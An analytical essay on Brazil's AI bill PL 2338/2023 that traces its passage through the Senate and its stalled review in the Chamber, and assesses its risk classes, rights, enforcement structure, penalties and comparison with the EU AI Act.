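# Should Brazil adopt its AI bill, PL 2338/2023?

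## How the bill came about and where it stands

PL 2338/2023 is a Brazilian bill (PL stands for *projeto de lei*) that would regulate artificial intelligence according to the risk of each use. It would ban some uses, impose extra duties on others, and set up a network of regulators to apply the rules. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024. Two years later, the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, has not voted on it, and Brazil has no general law on AI. When Brazilians argue about "the bill", they mean the version the Senate passed (the Senate text), because the Chamber has not produced its own.

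A Brazilian bill must pass both houses of Congress. Under Article 65 of the Constitution, the house where a bill begins sends it to the other for review. If the second house approves the text unchanged, it goes to the president, who can sign it or veto all or part of it. If the second house rejects the bill, the bill fails. If the second house amends it, the text returns to the first house, which can accept or reject the changes but cannot make new ones. PL 2338/2023 began in the Senate, so senators will make Congress's final decision on any changes by the deputies. Most drafting happens in committee, where a rapporteur, the legislator who writes the committee's report, may propose a replacement for the whole bill.

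### Two ideas of an AI law

The Chamber acted first, passing PL 21/2020, a short bill by Eduardo Bismarck, a deputy from Ceará. Its official summary describes it as setting "foundations, principles and guidelines" for developing and applying AI. The Senate took it up on 3 February 2022, according to the bill's official file, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 21, de 2020* (2020). A law of this kind states what AI should respect and leaves regulators and courts to decide what a bank or hospital must do. This makes it cheap to comply with and slow to go out of date, but it gives someone refused a loan by an algorithm little to rely on.

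On 17 February 2022, two weeks after that bill arrived, the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, set up a commission of jurists to draft a replacement. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes drew up its report. Patrícia Blanco, who chairs Congress's advisory council on the media, recounted this history in August 2026 in Senado Federal's *12ª Reunião de 2026 do Conselho de Comunicação Social* (2026), describing the commission as a diverse group with members from universities, the legal world, business and civil society. After about a year, the commission delivered a risk-based draft, which Pacheco filed under his own name on 3 May 2023 as PL 2338/2023.

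The nearest foreign model is the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024. The Act bans a short list of practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It allows high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and parts of policing, if the supplier manages the risks, documents the system, checks the data and makes human oversight possible. It requires disclosure for chatbots and synthetic media, adds no new duties for most other software, and sets separate rules for general-purpose models, which can serve many tasks.

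Digital-rights groups wanted a law that imposed duties. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of such groups, argued in its *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023) that responsibility has to start with the design of a system, because AI will otherwise entrench existing discrimination in Brazilian society. Much of the later debate is about whether such extensive duties suit a country that mostly buys its AI from abroad.

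### The Senate rewrites the bill, 2023–2024

In August 2023 the Senate created a temporary committee on AI, the CTIA, through a motion, Senado Federal's *Requerimento n° 722, de 2023* (2023). Its chair, Carlos Viana, said its job was to examine the bills connected with the jurists' report, in a session recorded in Senado Federal's *16ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024). The Senate bundled Pacheco's bill with PL 21/2020 and several others. The rapporteur and main author of the bill in the Senate was Eduardo Gomes, a member of the opposition Liberal Party (PL), the party of former president Jair Bolsonaro.

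The bill's official file, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), records that the CTIA held ten hearings between 17 October and 1 November 2023, on subjects including health care, elections and cybercrime, and that Gomes circulated a first replacement text on 24 April 2024. Two weeks later, the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), a research centre, sent him comments and complained of the short deadline in its *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024).

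Gomes presented his first formal report on 7 June 2024, when there were six amendments to consider. By 18 June, when he presented the second, senators had filed 93 more. That day Fabiano Contarato and Weverton, both from parties allied with the government, asked for time to study the text, and the committee agreed to hold further hearings, which took place on three consecutive days in early July. Witnesses included the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), Google, the banks' federation, a trade union centre and the singer Marisa Monte, who came with other artists as copyright became a more prominent issue. Gomes read a third version on 4 July.

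The committee was due to vote on 9 July. Marcos Rogério, a senator from Gomes's own party, filed one motion to postpone the debate and another to postpone the vote, and the committee put the matter off the same day. The file contains no reason for the delay, and the committee never voted on his motions, which Viana declared moot in November, so the delay cannot be attributed to Rogério alone. Two other senators, Izalci Lucas and Mecias de Jesus, were still filing amendments that week. The next hearing, on 4 September, suggests what the doubters wanted. It covered self-regulation and good practice, and two of the five witnesses came from policy bodies in Washington, one of them the technology industry's trade council. A third spoke for the CNI. A week later the Senate gave the committee another 60 days.

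Gomes presented a fourth version on 28 November. On 2 December alone, senators filed 47 amendments. He responded on 3 December with a fifth formal version, which partly accepted 58 amendments, up from 29. Congresso em Foco, a news site that covers Congress, noted that the committee was voting a year later than planned. The meeting was then postponed two more days, to 5 December, and in that time Gomes fully accepted one more amendment, by Marcos Rogério. The late negotiations also removed language on information integrity (the reliability of the information people receive), which the right had seen as an opening to censorship.

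The committee approved the text on 5 December. Brasil de Fato (2024) reported that, after an agreement between the party groups, it did so by symbolic vote, in which the chair asks those in favour to stay as they are and nobody counts the votes. Blanco said the committee had examined 197 amendments. This is the usual figure, but it is approximate, because the official numbering runs to 198 and senators asked to withdraw at least four of those. Gomes's final report accepted 27 amendments in full.

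Senators Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta voted against the bill in the plenary vote of 10 December, according to the official file. The file gives no count of votes in favour, which is consistent with another symbolic vote in which dissenters had their opposition noted. Some later articles wrongly call the vote unanimous, perhaps because of the committee stage or because the plenary changed so little. Three parties on different sides (the Workers' Party, the Liberal Party and the Progressives) had each requested a separate vote on an amendment, but all three withdrew their requests. Gomes recommended rejecting the 31 plenary amendments still standing, and the committee's text passed with only a drafting correction to one article. The Senate also shelved seven other AI bills, including PL 21/2020.

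Four of the 81 senators objected, which shows that nearly all of them could accept the deal. But the Senate held no roll call, so the result doesn't show how many actively wanted the law, which makes it hard to read as a mandate.

### The Chamber takes its time, 2025–2026

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025. In April, Hugo Motta, the Speaker of the Chamber, decided to give it to a special committee, a temporary body that replaces the several standing committees that would otherwise each review it. His two orders, in Câmara dos Deputados' *Ato da Presidência* (2025), provided for 34 full members and called the first meeting for 20 May. Luísa Canziani, of the centrist PSD, became chair. Motta chose the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro of the Progressives, who had earlier steered the tax reform through the Chamber. Such a committee normally has 40 plenary sessions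 to finish its work, according to Congresso em Foco, and can get more.

The committee's work plan (Comissão Especial do PL 2338/2023, *Plano de Trabalho*, 2025) called for hearings and seminars, then Ribeiro's report, then debate and a vote. The committee has completed the hearings and seminars. It held twelve hearings by 30 September 2025, the first of which dealt only with the work plan. Of the outside speakers at the other eleven, 33.1% came from business, 27.7% from government, 21.6% from civil society and 15% from the technical and scientific community, according to *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça, 2025), a study for the nonprofit Data Privacy Brasil.

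Those figures add up to only 97.4%. The printed 15% for scientists looks like a slip, since the study's own hearing-by-hearing numbers give them 17.6%, which brings the total to 100%. The shares are averages over hearings, so a session with five speakers counts as much as one with eight. The study did not check whether the groups that spoke as civil society were independent of corporate interests, though it calls that question relevant.

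The mix of speakers varied widely between sessions. At the hearing on national competitiveness, two thirds of the speakers came from business and none from civil society. Civil society also had no speakers at both sessions on infrastructure and regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new products under relaxed rules). It made up 80% of the speakers at the second session on copyright, where the category included many representatives of artists and publishers. Government speakers dominated the session on how to organise the regulators. Deputies therefore heard the economic case mostly from companies, while authors made most of the case for authors, and the two sides had few chances to answer each other in the same room.

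Rodrigues and colleagues found six recurring subjects: the balance between innovation and regulation, data centres and computing infrastructure, fundamental rights, copyright, digital sovereignty, and governance. Speakers disagreed on basic points of design. Some wanted a new regulator, while others preferred to strengthen the data protection authority (ANPD) or the telecoms agency. Some wanted separate rules for the large models underneath AI products, comparing this to regulating an engine separately from the car. A few public officials argued that small towns and start-ups should not face the same burdens as a federal ministry. The study also lists ideas that the Senate had barely considered, such as shared public computing for small firms, bioethics committees for medical AI, and a role for the states, with Piauí as the example.

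Data Privacy Brasil's study provides a useful count of speakers. It also concludes that the hearings made clear that regulation and innovation reinforce each other, but this is one position among several. The study itself reports speakers who expected the law to raise costs and keep new developers out, and it acknowledges that Congress has no consensus on the point. Data Privacy Brasil is also a participant in the debate, since its founding director testified before the CTIA in 2023.

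From October 2025 the committee continued its discussions at regional seminars, which Canziani presented as a chance to show successful uses of AI. At the committee's request, Carneiro and Fernandes, two of the Chamber's legislative consultants, summarised the Fortaleza seminar of 24 November in *Informação Técnica*.

A vote looked close in June 2026, when Sobreira (2026), in *IA, maioridade penal e Banco Central estarão no centro da agenda*, listed AI among the main items of Congress's week. On 9 June Motta postponed the vote. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reported his three reasons: Ribeiro had not finished his report, overdue items were blocking the Chamber's agenda, and the deputies still had to talk to the Senate. The last reason follows from Article 65, under which senators can strike out any change the deputies make. Without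 the Senate's prior agreement, the deputies could go through a hard vote on changes that the Senate then removes.

Eight days later Ribeiro asked Congress to give priority to a separate bill with incentives for data centres, but refused to put those incentives into the AI bill (Sobreira, 2026, *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*). By mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) described the result as a regulatory vacuum for companies. That is a little strong. Companies lack a general AI law and a date for one, but the data protection law applies to AI as it does to other software, and the same article warns companies of strict and immediate demands from the electoral court.

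On 3 August Blanco's council was still waiting for Ribeiro's report, "anxiously" in her word. On 1 October the bill was under discussion in the Chamber with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The Chamber considers attached proposals together with the main bill, and the rapporteur has to cover them all in one report. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won re-election on 25 October, so he would still be the president who signs or vetoes the bill.

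The promised vote did not follow the elections. News from Congress in November and the first days of December mentions neither a report by Ribeiro nor a date for one. In early December the Chamber did pass the digital markets bill, PL 4675/2025, which is easy to confuse with the AI bill because headlines describe it as "regulating big tech". The government's bill imposes special duties of competition and transparency on the largest platforms, as Bahia Notícias' *Motta adiou a votação de projeto do governo que prevê a regulação* explains. In Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*, Motta welcomed its passage and stressed that it forbids interference with content moderation or free speech. The vote shows that this Chamber will regulate technology companies after an election, but it is weak evidence about the AI bill, which would apply well beyond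 a handful of platforms, to any hospital, bank or public agency that uses a high-risk system.

Congress has little time left to act before its working year ends on 22 December and the legislature ends on 31 January 2027. The Chamber's standing rules shelve many unfinished bills when a legislature ends, but PL 2338/2023 will carry over because the rules exempt bills that came from the Senate. The special committee will dissolve, as all temporary committees do at the end of a legislature. If Ribeiro files no report before then, the Speaker whom the new Chamber elects in February will have to form another committee and choose a rapporteur, or take the bill straight to the floor under an urgency motion. The record of the hearings will remain on file, but many of the deputies who vote will not have attended them.

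## Risk classes, duties and the case for and against the European model

The current text of the bill, the Senate's revised version of 19 December 2024, bans uses of AI that it classes as excessive risk and imposes extra duties on those it classes as high risk. All other uses carry only a few basic obligations.

One example of how the classes work is a social security agency that uses AI to decide who is eligible for a benefit. In *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial (PL 2338/2023) e a Atuação Estatal*, Pinto studies the bill in this setting and asks whether regulation can help people obtain their benefits and reduce digital inequality in access to public services. Some Brazilian applicants have already gone to court over automatic refusals.

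### What falls outside the law, and who decides the class

Article 1 excludes four groups of systems: those people use privately for no economic purpose, those that serve only national defence, those still in research or testing (unless tested in real conditions), and those that only store and carry data for AI. None of these exclusions covers the agency's system once the agency puts it into service.

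Industry would like a longer list of exclusions. According to Carneiro and Fernandes's summary of the special committee's hearing on 16 September 2025, Marcos Ferrari of the telecoms association Conexis asked deputies to exclude any system that runs only on an organisation's "operational data". He defined this as information related to operations and confined to internal systems. His example was software that reroutes network traffic after a fault, which seems harmless, but the wording would cover far more. An employer could argue that its promotion software uses only internal records, and the benefits agency could argue the same about its own software.

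Developers and deployers may carry out a preliminary assessment of a system's risk before launch. The bill treats this as good practice and rewards it with more lenient penalties and faster certification. The original version, *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (Pacheco, 2023), made the assessment compulsory for every system. Mecias de Jesus, one of the senators who wanted it optional, proposed in *Emenda Nº* to call it expressly voluntary.

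Skipping the assessment does not change a system's class, so the agency would have to meet the high-risk duties either way. The regulator can also reclassify a system after hearing from the company. But a company that wrongly considers its product low risk may have no record of its reasoning, and the regulator may never learn that the product exists.

Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA*, a briefing for deputies, calls for the assessment to be compulsory again, with a simpler version for small firms. It overstates its case in claiming that this would not affect innovation at all because the law exempts research. The exemption ends at launch, which is when every company would have to do the paperwork. Still, a short self-assessment is a modest burden, and the government's digital arm wants one too. Renan Gaya, a director at the Ministry of Management, asked the September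 hearing for a compulsory assessment with an official simplified method, ready within two years. Deputies could make this change without disrupting the rest of the bill.

### The banned uses

Article 13 bans AI meant to exploit people's vulnerabilities, predict crime from someone's character or past behaviour, help produce child sexual abuse material, or induce people to harm themselves or others. It also bars public authorities from giving people a universal score for their social behaviour and using it, illegitimately or disproportionately, to control access to services. The benefits agency could therefore check an applicant's income but could not rank applicants as good or bad citizens.

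Article 13 also bans autonomous weapons, but Article 1 excludes systems that serve only national defence, so the ban covers little beyond weapons held by police or private parties. The bill is similarly inconsistent on crime prediction, which Article 13 bans but Article 14 partly allows as a high-risk use when administrative authorities profile people to predict offences.

The most disputed ban concerns real-time biometric identification at a distance in public places, such as cameras that compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. It has four exceptions:

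- criminal investigations, with a judge's prior authorisation, reasonable evidence against the suspect and no other way to obtain the proof, and not for minor offences
- searches for victims and missing people, and serious and imminent threats to life or physical safety
- crimes in progress that carry more than two years in prison, if the police inform a judge immediately
- the recapture of fugitives and the enforcement of arrest warrants and other court orders.

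The last exception is very wide, because there are always outstanding warrants, and to find one wanted person a camera has to scan everyone who walks past. Pacheco's original bill required a specific federal law and judicial authorisation before the police could use such systems. The EU AI Act also restricts police use more tightly, limiting searches for suspects to a list of serious crimes and requiring a judge or independent authority to approve each use, in advance except in emergencies.

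Coalizão Direitos na Rede wants a complete ban on police use of biometric identification. It says the police have detained innocent people after false matches, and that Black Brazilians are in particular danger. It also argues that the bill's exceptions legalise much of what the police already do, and leave those uses with no risk class or governance rules. The coalition is right about legalisation, but its complaint about missing rules overlooks Article 23, which requires public bodies to carry out an impact assessment before they use biometric identification. The coalition's replacement wording deletes the exceptions but limits the ban to "public security". Read literally, that would allow a shopping centre to scan its customers' faces, which the Senate text forbids.

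Its objection to the words "for the purpose of" is stronger, because they tie several bans to the intention behind a system, which is hard to prove. The developer of an image generator that readily produces child abuse material could reply that it built the tool for something else. The bill narrows this loophole by requiring developers to take measures against banned uses of their products, but a ban that covered effects as well as purposes would close it.

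### The high-risk list

Article 14 names twelve high-risk uses. They include safety devices in critical infrastructure, student admissions, hiring and dismissal, access to essential services, the ranking of emergency calls, help to judges in applying the law, self-driving vehicles, medical diagnosis, police data analysis, emotion recognition and border control. Several count as high-risk only when they pose a significant risk to people's physical safety. A system is not high-risk if it performs a narrow procedural task or has no influence on the decision.

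The agency's system falls under the entry on essential services, which expressly covers eligibility for public assistance and social security. Under the Senate text, the entry applies even if an official signs the decision, as long as the system influences it.

Regulators can add a use to the list if it meets at least one of ten criteria, including serious potential for harm or discrimination, effects on vulnerable groups, irreversible damage and a record of past harm. They must first consult the public, hear from the affected industries and study the regulatory impact. At the September hearing, Jonathan Goudinho of IBM called criteria such as "potential harm" and "reversibility" too elastic, and proposed scales of severity and probability like those companies use in risk management. Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the rapporteur, agreed that the definitions needed tightening. IBM has a point, since almost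 any system used at scale will affect somebody vulnerable, and meeting one criterion is enough.

Coalizão Direitos na Rede considers the high-risk list too short. It wants the list to include credit scoring, as Pacheco's original did, and the algorithms that choose what people see on large platforms. According to a Senado Federal report, Marcos Rogério, Mecias de Jesus and Izalci Lucas proposed in the Senate committee that internet applications be taken off the list, and the final text omits these applications. A researcher told Brasil de Fato that the bill's controls were only "partially sufficient" because so much had moved out of the high-risk class and from binding rules into good practice.

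The coalition's case is stronger on credit scoring than on platforms. A credit score can shut someone out of a loan or a home, much as an eligibility system can deny someone a benefit, and the EU classes credit scoring as high risk. Ranking posts affects people less directly and raises free speech questions, which Article 77 leaves to a separate law.

### What the agency would owe, and what the applicant could demand

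Before the system goes live, its developer or the agency, depending on their roles, would have to complete an algorithmic impact assessment. This would cover the system's risks and benefits for fundamental rights, measures to reduce the risks, and how well those measures work. The agency, for instance, would have to find out whether the system wrongly refuses rural applicants more often than urban ones, and decide what to do about any difference. The conclusions would be public, except for trade secrets, and the assessment would continue for as long as the system is in use.

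The developer must test the system, record how it operates, reduce discriminatory bias and give the agency the information it needs to interpret the results. The agency must document its own use, including how far people supervise the system. If the agency substantially changes the system or gives it a new purpose, the bill treats the agency as a developer.

Under Article 23, public bodies would also have to log who used an AI system, for which case and why, and publish their preliminary assessments. If the impact assessment reveals risks that they cannot eliminate or substantially reduce, they would have to stop using the system. Private companies would face no such rule unless they run public services. Gaya suggested extending it to everyone, and it is hard to see why an employer should be allowed to keep using a hiring system that a ministry would have to stop using.

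The applicant, like anyone affected by AI, has a right to know that AI is involved, to privacy and to protection from unlawful discrimination. Because the system is high risk, the applicant could also demand a free explanation in plain language, contest the result and ask for a person to review it. If the agency refused, the applicant could complain to the regulator or go to court.

These rights are weaker than those in the original bill, which covered people affected by any AI system, though some rights applied only when the decision had significant effects. The original bill also set a fifteen-day deadline for explanations, while the Senate text requires only a "reasonable" period that regulators will define. The Senate text does not require human supervision where it is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, though the agency would then need an effective alternative. The applicant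 would still gain something, because Brazil's data protection law lets people request a review of fully automated decisions but does not require a human to do it.

### The amendment of September 2025

Gaya also proposed a narrower high-risk entry for essential services. A system would be high risk only if it both acts with a high degree of autonomy and is the determining factor in a final decision that may restrict someone's rights. Legislation or a later regulation would define which services are essential.

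| How the agency uses the system | Senate text | With the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| It refuses claims without human involvement | High risk | High risk, if the benefit counts as essential |
| It recommends refusal and an official decides | High risk | Probably not high risk |
| It only checks that forms are complete | Not high risk | Not high risk |

The amendment would matter most in the middle row. The agency would no longer need an impact assessment, and the applicant would lose the bill's rights to an explanation and a human review. General administrative law would still require the agency to give reasons for a refusal, but not necessarily to explain how the system reached its recommendation.

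As a partial remedy, Gaya proposed that when AI supports an official's decision, the agency must explain the criteria and general workings that contributed to it. But he put this rule in Article 23, which covers only high-risk systems, and his other amendment would take most tools that support decisions on benefits out of that class. The rule would therefore rarely help the people it seems designed for.

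His reasons still deserve weight. He told the committee that 42 federal bodies were running 117 AI systems, and that states and municipalities differ greatly in capacity. A small town that wants software to help a social worker sort claims may give up if it has to do the same paperwork as a ministry. If an official has actually examined the file, a second human review may add little.

The problem is the condition of high autonomy, because an official with hundreds of files to clear will tend to follow the system's recommendation, which then determines the outcome in practice even though the official formally makes the decision. Deputies could drop that condition and keep the requirement that the system be decisive, judged by how often officials depart from its recommendations. The EU would probably still classify the middle case as high risk, because its exemption for minor or preparatory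 tasks does not apply to systems that profile people.

### General-purpose and generative models

A general-purpose model has no single use, so a list of uses is a poor way to classify it. The bill therefore requires every developer of a general-purpose or generative system to carry out the preliminary assessment that is optional for others. If the assessment shows systemic risk, the developer must, before a commercial launch, document its tests and the risks it could not remove, use lawfully collected data, publish a summary of the training data, try to reduce energy use and write instructions that other companies can follow.

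The EU divides these duties differently. It requires technical documentation and a training-data summary from nearly all general-purpose models, with some relief for open-source ones, and reserves safety testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity duties for models with systemic risk. It presumes systemic risk when a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The Brazilian definition sets no numerical threshold and refers instead to possible adverse effects with a significant impact on fundamental rights. This definition will go out of date more slowly than a compute threshold, but a developer can't tell in advance whether its model meets it.

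The heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk that a developer releases commercially, and regulators may simplify or waive those duties. Goudinho is therefore only partly right that the rules burden open and free models regardless of who makes them and why. But an open-source licence brings no exemption by itself, and, as he said, much of the promised relief depends on regulations nobody has written.

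His other example is more persuasive. A company may offer a language model through an online interface to both a shop and a hospital, and only the hospital's use is high risk. The model's developer cannot assess a diagnostic tool it has never seen. In the benefits case, the agency should lead the impact assessment and the model's developer should supply the technical facts. The bill implies this division by tying the duty to each party's role, but deputies could make it explicit.

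### Is the bill a copy of the EU AI Act?

A critique of an earlier draft, published by RedeGN, called the bill "extremely similar" to the European Act and said its drafters had given little thought to Brazil. It also warned that Europe's campaign against large technology companies is partly geopolitics, which Brazil has no reason to adopt. ITS Rio (2024) proposed a different three-part framework to the Senate, with one part devoted to competition, including jobs in Brazil and protection for new entrants.

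Critics are right that the bill's structure resembles the EU's. Its risk classes, much of its high-risk list and its separate rules for general-purpose models all have close European counterparts. The duties differ more. The EU places the main burden on suppliers, who must show that a high-risk system conforms to the rules before selling it. Brazil would make such certification optional, but it would require an impact assessment for every high-risk system, public or private. The EU requires its version mainly from public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain lenders and insurers.

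The clearest difference is that the Brazilian bill has a chapter on rights. FIEMG's *Privacidade em Pauta*, a guide for companies from the industry federation of Minas Gerais, notes that the European Act scatters the rights of affected people through its text instead of listing them in one article. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions, but no general right to human review. The Brazilian bill therefore protects the benefit applicant better than the Act does, but gives less protection to someone who wants a loan or whose employer wants to read emotions from faces. Europe generally bans that practice at work, while Brazil would allow it as a high-risk use.

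Supporters stress the parts of the bill that were developed in Brazil. CGI.br, the committee of government, business, academic and civil society members that guides Brazil's internet policy, welcomed the incentives for buying Brazilian AI and a structure that keeps a role for sectoral regulators. These provisions matter, but many only set goals. The charge that the bill copies the European model is also a weak reason to vote either way, because a rule's origin doesn't determine whether it will work.

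### What compliance would cost

Industry's main complaint is cost, but the evidence for it is thin. FIEMG's guide says that human review of every automated decision could be expensive and complex, but it gives no figure and uses the point to justify the Senate's choice to limit review to high-risk systems. The guide also needs careful reading because its definitions of AI and the companies involved use terms from Pacheco's original bill, even though it is presented as based on the December 2024 text.

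Counting the systems that would face the heavier rules would at least show how widely the costs fall. ITS Rio's *100 IA* examines how the bill's risk classes apply to AI uses in practice, but it relies on the June 2024 draft, which predates the Senate's last round of cuts. Even an up-to-date count would not show how large the costs are, because a hospital's diagnostic tool and a school's admissions software would count equally even if one cost more to document.

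Fixed costs threaten small companies most. The bill gives start-ups priority in supervised trials and tells sectoral regulators to write lighter criteria for small firms that help develop the national industry. Greyce Elias, a deputy, worried in September that a rigid law would still drive developers to other countries. Coalizão Direitos na Rede opposes lighter duties for high-risk products, arguing that a large group could let a small firm build a risky system and then buy the firm. That is a real danger, but regulators could address it by ending the relief on the day of the sale, without making every start-up bear the full cost of compliance.

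Supporters of the bill also argue that the harm is already happening. In Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024), Paula Guedes of the coalition urged approval because companies already use AI in Brazil, and described the text as securing a minimum. Data Privacy Brasil also argues that regulation helps innovation. Neither argument shows that each duty justifies its cost. For the benefits agency, though, the comparison is fairly easy, because wrongful refusals cause hardship and also cost money in appeals and lawsuits.

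### Europe's second thoughts

The EU's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to delay them until December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and public benefits, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The agreement also extends some of the relief for small companies to somewhat larger ones. It keeps the risk classes, and eligibility for public benefits remains a high-risk use.

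Alexandre Freire, a critic of the bill and a board member of the telecoms regulator Anatel, had already told the September hearing that the European model had quickly become outdated and that Brazil might do better with a law of principles. The delay strengthens his case against detailed rules that come before the technical standards companies need to follow them. It gives less support to a law of principles alone, which would leave the benefit applicant with much the same difficulty as today.

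Both systems can also be updated. The EU Act requires regular reviews of its lists of banned and high-risk uses, and the European Commission's *Relatório da Comissão ao Parlamento Europeu e ao Conselho* (2026) addressed whether to revise them. Brazilian regulators could add high-risk uses at any time. Pacheco's version also let them add bans, but the Senate dropped that power, so banning a new kind of abuse would require Congress to act.

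The timing is better for Brazil than the critics suggest. The bans and the rules for general-purpose AI would apply 180 days after publication, and most of the high-risk duties after two years. If the president signed the law in early 2027, those duties would begin in early 2029, more than a year after Europe's new date for listed uses, and Brazilian regulators could adopt any European standards that had worked. Ribeiro may not want to wait that long, since he told the September hearing that two years was an eternity in AI.

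## Who would enforce the law, who would pay for harm, and the free-speech objection

The bill leaves much of its detail to the National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA), a network of existing bodies. The data protection authority, the ANPD, would coordinate the network. Regulators such as the Central Bank and the health agency Anvisa would still oversee their own sectors. Two other bodies, one for regulatory cooperation and one made up of scientists, would advise.

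### How the regulators would divide the work

*Complementação de Voto*, Gomes's report and replacement text of 3 December 2024, gave the ANPD responsibility for the rules that apply to everyone. The ANPD would decide what companies must publish about their AI systems, how they carry out an impact assessment and how they report serious incidents. Sector regulators would write the specific rules for their fields, supervise companies and punish those that break the rules.

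Where an economic activity has no regulator, as with most retail, the ANPD would do all of this itself. Senators Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus called this an undue concentration of power and tried to delete the provision. Gomes kept it but clarified that it applies only where no sector regulator exists.

The sector regulators would also hold most of the power to extend the high-risk list. Each would decide which uses in its field count as high risk, and the ANPD would publish the combined list. The ANPD could also reclassify an individual system "in collaboration" with the sector regulators. If Anvisa considered a hospital's triage software low risk but the ANPD thought it discriminated against older patients, the hospital could get conflicting answers, because the bill puts neither body above the other and offers only cooperation agreements to settle the matter.

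The gap is more serious for the benefits agency. The ANPD's fallback power covers "economic activities", and paying social security is not obviously one. The bill's definition of a sector regulator includes federal bodies that regulate government activity, so the ministry responsible for the benefits could supervise its own software. The ANPD could still audit the system and demand information about it. Deputies could close the gap by extending the fallback power to public services.

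### The penalties

The maximum fine is R$50 million per infraction. For a private company, the bill also limits the fine to 2% of its group's gross revenue in Brazil in the previous year, excluding taxes. Courts would probably read R$50 million as an absolute cap, as it is in the data protection law, which uses the same two figures. But the clause is clumsily worded, and a regulator might try to treat the 2% as an alternative to the R$50 million.

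On that reading, the maximum fine reaches the cap when a group has R$2.5 billion in Brazilian revenue. For a group with twenty times that revenue, the largest fine is 0.1% of revenue. For a banned use, the EU can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Brazilian cap is less than €10 million, so a large technology company could treat a single fine as a cost of doing business.

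The other penalties are more of a threat. Regulators could suspend an AI system temporarily or permanently, forbid a company to use certain databases, publicise the infraction, or exclude the company from supervised trials for up to five years. They could also act before a case ends if they fear irreparable harm. A company that used AI in a banned way would face at least a fine and a full or partial suspension of its activities. This is severe, given how loosely the bill defines some of the bans. Deputies could limit the suspension to the offending system.

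Public bodies would face the same penalties except the fines. Several authorities could penalize a company in a regulated sector for the same conduct, because Gomes rejected an amendment against cumulative penalties. Earlier penalties would be only one factor in setting later ones.

### The constitutional objection and the government's second bill

Under Brazil's Constitution, only the president may propose laws that create federal executive bodies. The Supreme Court applies the same rule to laws that give existing bodies new duties, and it has held that a law proposed by anyone else remains invalid even if the president signs it. A senator proposed the bill, yet the Senate text names the ANPD as coordinator, gives it a long list of powers and creates two councils. Anyone with standing could therefore ask the court to strike down the chapter on enforcement.

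Gomes's first draft, of April 2024, ran less of this risk because it left the choice of coordinator to the executive, as the ANPD (2024) noted in comments to the committee that May. The ANPD recommended itself for the job in those comments, arguing that it already protects personal data across all sectors. The Senate eventually agreed, which made the objection harder to answer.

The government's remedy is PL 6237/2025, which would create much the same system, also called the SIA, but on the president's initiative. President Lula sent it to Congress with a message dated 8 December 2025. IAB's *Indicação nº 121/2025* (2025) proposes that the Brazilian bar institute study the plan. In May 2026, a column in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) predicted that the Chamber would consider both bills together. The Chamber has passed neither, and the government's bill would still have to go through the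 Senate.

The 2018 data protection law is a close precedent. President Michel Temer vetoed the articles that created its regulator, the ANPD, for the same constitutional reason. He then created the agency through a provisional measure (a decree that takes effect at once but lapses unless Congress approves it), and the law survived. The objection is therefore a good reason to pass the second bill, but not to reject the first. If Congress passed only the main bill, however, Lula would have to either sign a chapter that the court might annul, or veto the chapter and leave companies with duties but no coordinator to explain them.

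The second bill would also make a new Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence (CBIA) the highest authority, according to a CGI.br (2026) note comparing the two texts. The council, made up of the ANPD and five ministries, would coordinate and supervise national AI policy, while the ANPD would still issue general rules and regulate sectors that have no regulator. CGI.br welcomed the collaborative design, but it has an interest in the outcome because it asked for a seat on the advisory committee for regulation.

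A council of ministers can reasonably decide how much Brazil should spend on computing, but it is a poor judge of whether a ministry's own software breaks the law. Deputies could keep the council and state that it has no say over individual investigations or penalties.

### Whether the ANPD is up to the job

The ANPD has become more independent since the Senate voted on the AI bill. It began as part of the president's office and gained a separate legal identity in 2022. On 17 September 2025 Lula issued a provisional measure that made it a regulatory agency and changed "authority" in its name to "agency" (Senado Federal, *Sumário Executivo de Medida Provisória*, 2025). The Chamber approved the measure on 9 February 2026 and the Senate on 24 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Presidential Provisional Measure No. 1317 entered into force*. The measure became permanent the next day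 as Law 15,352.

Agency status matters because Brazilian law protects regulatory agencies from ministers' orders and gives their directors fixed terms. The ANPD remains linked to the Ministry of Justice, and the president still nominates its directors, subject to Senate approval. This is the usual arrangement for Brazilian regulators, including those for telecoms and medicines, so opponents of the bill would have trouble explaining why it is inadequate for AI.

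Staffing is the weaker point. Diário Oficial da União's *Lei nº 15.352, de 25 de fevereiro de 2026* (2026) creates a career of data protection regulators so that the agency can recruit its own specialists. The posts in its staffing table total 218. MLex's *Brazil's ANPD could triple staff in focus on online child protection* reported that the restructuring could triple the agency's workforce.

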